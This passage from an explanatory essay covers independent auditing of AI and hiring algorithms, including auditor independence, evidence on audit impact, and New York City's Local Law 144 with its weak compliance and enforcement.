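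Of the respondents, 95% supported compulsory audits, 53% for high-stakes systems only and 42% for all systems. Auditors would gain business from such a law, so their support should count for less. But most respondents were not auditors, and this self-interest cannot explain their support, though people who work on audits are likely to believe in them.

The researchers make six recommendations:

1. The law should require owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clear standards.
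2. Companies and public bodies should tell people when an algorithm is making decisions about them.
3. Auditees should have to disclose the key findings.
4. Auditors should consider real-world harm, with standard ways for people to report it.
5. Auditors should involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm.
6. The field should evaluate auditors formally and perhaps accredit them.

The first four have broad support among auditors and others, while the last two are more controversial among auditors. None of the six expressly stops the auditee from choosing its auditor. The disclosure rule would instead address the last step of the argument against hired auditors. If the law made key findings public, a client could no longer demand complete secrecy, and an auditor would have more of a reputation to protect.

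### The reply that insiders see more

Defenders of hired and in-house auditors can answer that independence reduces an auditor's access. Mökander and Floridi accept that in-house auditors may overlook serious flaws because they expect to find none, but point out that outsiders usually see less of a company's internal processes. The survey supports this point for in-house auditors. No first-party auditor reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, while 50% of third-party auditors did.

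Second-party auditors did no better than outsiders, at 58%. A contract apparently does not guarantee access, so a company that hires an auditor may get favourable publicity without opening its systems. However, the survey reached only 12 first-party, 16 second-party and 11 third-party auditors, so one or two different answers could reverse the order of the second- and third-party groups.

Outsiders also face legal risks. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. A journalist who audits algorithms told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that US anti-hacking law "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do".

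How much the reply helps EBA depends on what the auditor examines. ProPublica could test Northpointe's scores from outside because the scores had visible effects on defendants. AstraZeneca's auditors questioned managers and read internal documents, which no journalist could have done. Auditors of a company's processes almost always need the company's consent unless the law compels access.

But the law can intervene. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields such as finance, health and transport, and found that every system gave auditors some access to confidential information. Companies can give access without handing over trade secrets. NIST, for example, tests face recognition models through a special interface that lets companies protect the models themselves. The trade-off between access and independence in voluntary EBA therefore arises because companies control the access.

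### Accreditation and other remedies

Accreditation is the most familiar remedy from other professions. In every system Raji and colleagues surveyed where the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, an official body must first approve the auditor. They recommend accreditation for AI auditors too, along with training and common standards. The evidence for training is good, because inspection teams with more training find more violations. The evidence that licensing raises quality is weaker, and several studies of accountants found no meaningful effect.

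Auditors surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues put accreditation among their lowest priorities for regulation. The researchers list two legitimate worries, that accreditation could become a rubber stamp and that it could shut out journalists and community groups. But they also heard auditors complain that their peers' work was not rigorous. Accreditation could help with that because it deals with competence, but it does much less to make auditors independent, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed.

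Raji and colleagues therefore go further and suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. They also propose an oversight board that could discipline auditors, make companies change auditors, and forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit. It would be modelled on the board that the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal. Auditors would file every report in a register, with at least a summary open to the public or to people with an approved reason to see it.

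The EU has adopted some of these ideas for large platforms. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act limits the other services an auditor can sell to a platform and the length of an engagement. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor, and the experimental evidence of bias is strongest for those two arrangements. The second round of audit reports came out in late November and early December 2025 for every designated service except Temu and XNXX.com, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. A regulator could send a second auditor to a random sample of these platforms, as Duflo and colleagues did with industrial plants in Gujarat, at least for the duties that two auditors would measure in the same way.

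## Accountability: what follows when an audit finds a fault

Even an independent auditor can usually only report a fault, and someone else has to act on it. In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave a widely used definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as a company, and a forum, such as a regulator, a court or the public. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

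An audit mainly improves a company's explanation of its conduct, because the auditor can check it. If the auditor works to a clear standard, the report may also include a judgement. But a report cannot impose consequences, and no outside forum sees it if it stays inside the company. At AstraZeneca, managers explained their conduct to auditors the company had hired, so only AstraZeneca could act on the findings. A conscientious board might well do so, but most auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey had made recommendations that the auditee did not follow.

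### Which audits lead to change

Birhane and colleagues tried to trace what happened after audits of many kinds. They reviewed 341 academic papers published between 2018 and 2022, nearly all at computing conferences. Most of the papers examined a product, model or algorithm, while others looked at training data, the wider setting in which a system operates, or auditing itself. The researchers also selected auditors outside universities (three law firms, three consultancies, two news outlets, six civil society organisations and two government bodies) and read their reports, their websites and news about them. They defined impact broadly, counting even media coverage of a neglected harm.

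| Auditors | Impact that Birhane and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear. Companies improved their products after Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of face analysis software, and another audit led to the withdrawal of a large image dataset |
| Journalists | The greatest of any group. Their audits inspired regulatory action, including a US settlement that made Facebook stop using a special audience tool for housing advertisements |
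| Civil society | Often significant, frequently through the courts. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) won an injunction against algorithmic welfare cuts in Idaho |
| Government bodies | Dependent on legal powers. Britain's data protection regulator fined TikTok £12.7 million, while NIST cannot enforce its own guidance |
| Law firms | Divided. Foxglove, a non-profit, contributed to the reversal of an algorithm that graded British school exams, but the effects of two commercial firms' audits are not evident |
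| Consultancies | Mostly unclear, though ORCAA had some indirect influence on US policy |

The audits that led to change tended to have three features. They named a specific target and made specific demands, as Gender Shades did, whereas critics of ORCAA's HireVue audit found it too general to support any particular demand. Effective auditors also worked to communicate their results and organise people around them, while academics mostly stopped after measuring the problem. Finally, the auditors had some power over the auditee, either their own, as a regulator has, or drawn from courts, the press or the people a system had harmed.

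Birhane and colleagues conclude that the type of auditor and the timing of the audit matter less than these features. Staff and contractors can examine a system before its release but may fail to persuade managers to change it, and outsiders can publish freely but companies can ignore them. The conclusion is plausible, but it does not fit well with their own results, in which journalists did best and the effects of hired auditors were hard to find. Outsiders may do better only because they are freer to name a target and publicise a fault. The review cannot show whether this is so, because it did not compare similar audits by different types of auditor.

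The comparison between groups is weak for other reasons too. The researchers searched conference proceedings systematically for academic audits but picked the other auditors by prominence. ProPublica and The Markup are prominent partly because some of their investigations led to changes, so a random sample of journalists' audits would probably show less impact. Counting media coverage as impact also favours journalists. The impact of confidential audits is undercounted, because a company that quietly fixes a fault leaves no document for a researcher to find.

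The review is therefore poor evidence that ethics-based auditing (EBA) has no effect, but better evidence of what EBA often lacks. AstraZeneca's auditors examined the company's governance more than particular products, they published nothing themselves, and the company could ignore them.

### Arguments for and against compulsory audits

A company that expects an unflattering result can decline a voluntary audit, or agree to one that covers only its least troublesome product. A mandate can remove both options, and can require every company to use the same measure and give the results to a regulator with the power to act. These are the main arguments for mandates, and nearly all respondents to Costanza-Chock and colleagues' survey supported some form of compulsory audit.

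Opponents worry about cost, and about auditors who approve whatever they see because the law has made auditing routine. Companies will also press for a definition of the law's scope that leaves them out. An audit may also lend legitimacy to a system that nobody should use. Birhane and colleagues point out that audits are a poor tool for some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance. A face recognition system could be equally accurate for every ethnic group and still frighten people away from a protest.

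Many of these arguments came up in New York City, which in 2021 passed Local Law 144, the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed 46 public comments on the final draft of the law's rules. Software vendors and hiring platforms called the draft too broad and burdensome, and one platform wanted to let an internal team do the audit instead of an independent auditor. Civil society groups thought the draft was too narrow. One local coalition opposed the law altogether because it ignored algorithms that assign work or discipline staff.

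### How Local Law 144 works

The law took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

The auditor mainly measures the impact ratio, the same comparison of selection rates that underlies the four-fifths rule in HireVue's audit. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75, below the rule's threshold of 0.8. For a tool that scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

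An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 has to publish the figure but can keep using the tool. Employers can be fined $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for skipping the audit, the posting or the notice, but not for using a tool that treats groups unequally. In Bovens's terms, the law requires an explanation and leaves most of the judgement and consequences to others. The law's supporters hoped that applicants would avoid employers with bad results and that the fear of lawsuits would push companies towards fairer tools. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so a low ratio could help someone sue.

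### Why silence does not prove a breach

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students look for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, mostly ones that had hired Cornell graduates, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

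These figures do not show that the rest broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for an employer's silence. It may:

- use no such tool;
- not know about the law;
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have had an audit and kept it private;
- notify candidates by email or post instead of on its website;
- have posted the documents where nobody can find them.

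The researchers call this situation "null compliance": outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell how many should.

Most of the uncertainty comes from how the law defines the tools it covers. A tool is covered only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions. The law might therefore apply to only one of two employers using the same software, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

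The published results look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, possibly most, violate the four-fifths rule, though the tools in the published reports may be fair. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues calculate that the maximum fine is $547,500 a year, less than a federal discrimination case could cost. An employer with a bad result may therefore find it cheaper to break the city's law than to publish evidence against itself. They also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

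### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Audits* that they had found 116 bias audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register. Some employers or auditors had also replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

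Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues show that such gaps could hide violations of the four-fifths rule. For example, a tool that selects 40 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women has a ratio of 0.875, above the rule's threshold of 0.8. Suppose it also selects five of another 50 applicants who did not state their sex. If all 50 were women, which nobody can tell from the audit, the true rate for women is 40 out of 150, or about 27%, and the ratio drops to 0.67.

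The researchers also criticise the required measures for not reflecting how employers use the tools. For example, an employer might interview only the top tenth of applicants, and a comparison of scores above the median could miss a large gap at the top. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which campaigns on these issues, but they have released their data and code so others can check the work.

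Interviews by Groves and colleagues help explain the poor quality. Between July and December 2023, the researchers spoke to 16 people who worked on audits under the law. Most liked its aims but thought it ineffective. Software vendors often resisted handing over data, because the law puts duties on employers, not vendors. One client with no data on gender assumed that half its applicants were women. An auditor said the guidance on sampling was so loose that someone acting in bad faith could easily choose data that would give "stellar results".

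The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as independent. Some employers had let another internal department do the audit. Some auditors saw no problem with advising the companies they audited, while others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice.

This group is small, and many of its members sell audits or related services. Some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules. But auditors have no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily someone could manipulate their results.

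### Enforcement and the state of the law in late 2026

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

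The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. All 32 came from Cornell and ACLU lists of companies with published audits, so the department was checking only employers that had posted something, when the larger question was about those that had not.

Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the law does allow such investigations but that the department rarely conducted them. If the Comptroller is right, much of the weakness lay in how the city used the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells advice on such audits, report that the department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations.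 The department refused to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money and staff, a new analytics division and an early focus on algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). Stricter enforcement therefore seems likely. But the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) contains no plan to change the rules on hiring tools before July 2027, so employers will probably keep their discretion over whether the law applies. The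 city's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Audit mandates elsewhere

Few other laws require an outside audit. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of AI use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). Unlike New York, Illinois does not require employers to hire an auditor to look for discrimination. Colorado's rules against algorithmic bias in insurance do not require independent audits either, as Groves and colleagues note. In September 2026, the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) described enacted AI legislation around the country as limited in number and reach.

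The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, do their own conformity assessments. Outside bodies take part in assessing some biometric systems and products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside approval. The EU's clearest mandate for outside audits of digital services is still Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, which covers only the largest platforms and search engines.

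### Which failures a better law could avoid

Much of what went wrong in New York was specific to Local Law 144, and a legislature could change the rules without giving up on mandates. Wright and colleagues propose defining a tool by its purpose, so that the law would cover any software that ranks or scores applicants, however the employer claims to use it. They also want a common register of reports and suggest that a law could set a minimum impact ratio. A legislature could also put duties on vendors, which would help auditors get data.

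Other problems would be harder to avoid. Any mandate needs a definition, and the interviewees who knew how New York's law came about said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken it. Any company that must publish its faults has a reason to hide them, unless the regulator is likely to notice or the law limits how others can use the report in court. The regulator also needs staff who will look for hidden faults. A mandate can evidently work, but it needs other measures to support it. Gujarat's compulsory pollution audits became accurate only after researchers changed the auditors' terms of work.

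The evidence on the opponents' other objections is mixed. Cost does matter to companies, since auditors said that clients' first question was often whether an audit was worth the money. Almost no ratios fell below 0.8, which could reflect routine approval, but selective publication would produce the same pattern. The worry about legitimacy has more support. Gerchick and colleagues point out that when the law took effect, some news outlets told readers that companies would now have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". An employer could comply even by publishing results that showed it was.

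The law did make some audit results public. Few auditors in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' earlier survey shared any results, but with some patience anyone can now read more than a hundred New York audits. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes others doing the same. Whether this helped applicants depends on whether the people who replaced the software were fairer than it was.

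A law that required EBA would have the same problems, and they would be harder to solve. Employers and auditors found ways around the impact ratio even though it is a number. Most ethical principles have no comparable measure, so a legislature would have to write its own standard or let companies choose undemanding ones. It could more realistically require companies that advertise an ethics audit to publish the findings, which would reduce some audit-washing.

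New York's experience partly supports the advocates' view that EBA can complement law. Several of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed used the compulsory bias audit as an opening to sell ethics training and broader advice on responsible AI, and one said the law had got clients thinking about the subject. Two of them said this work paid better than helping companies with the audits.
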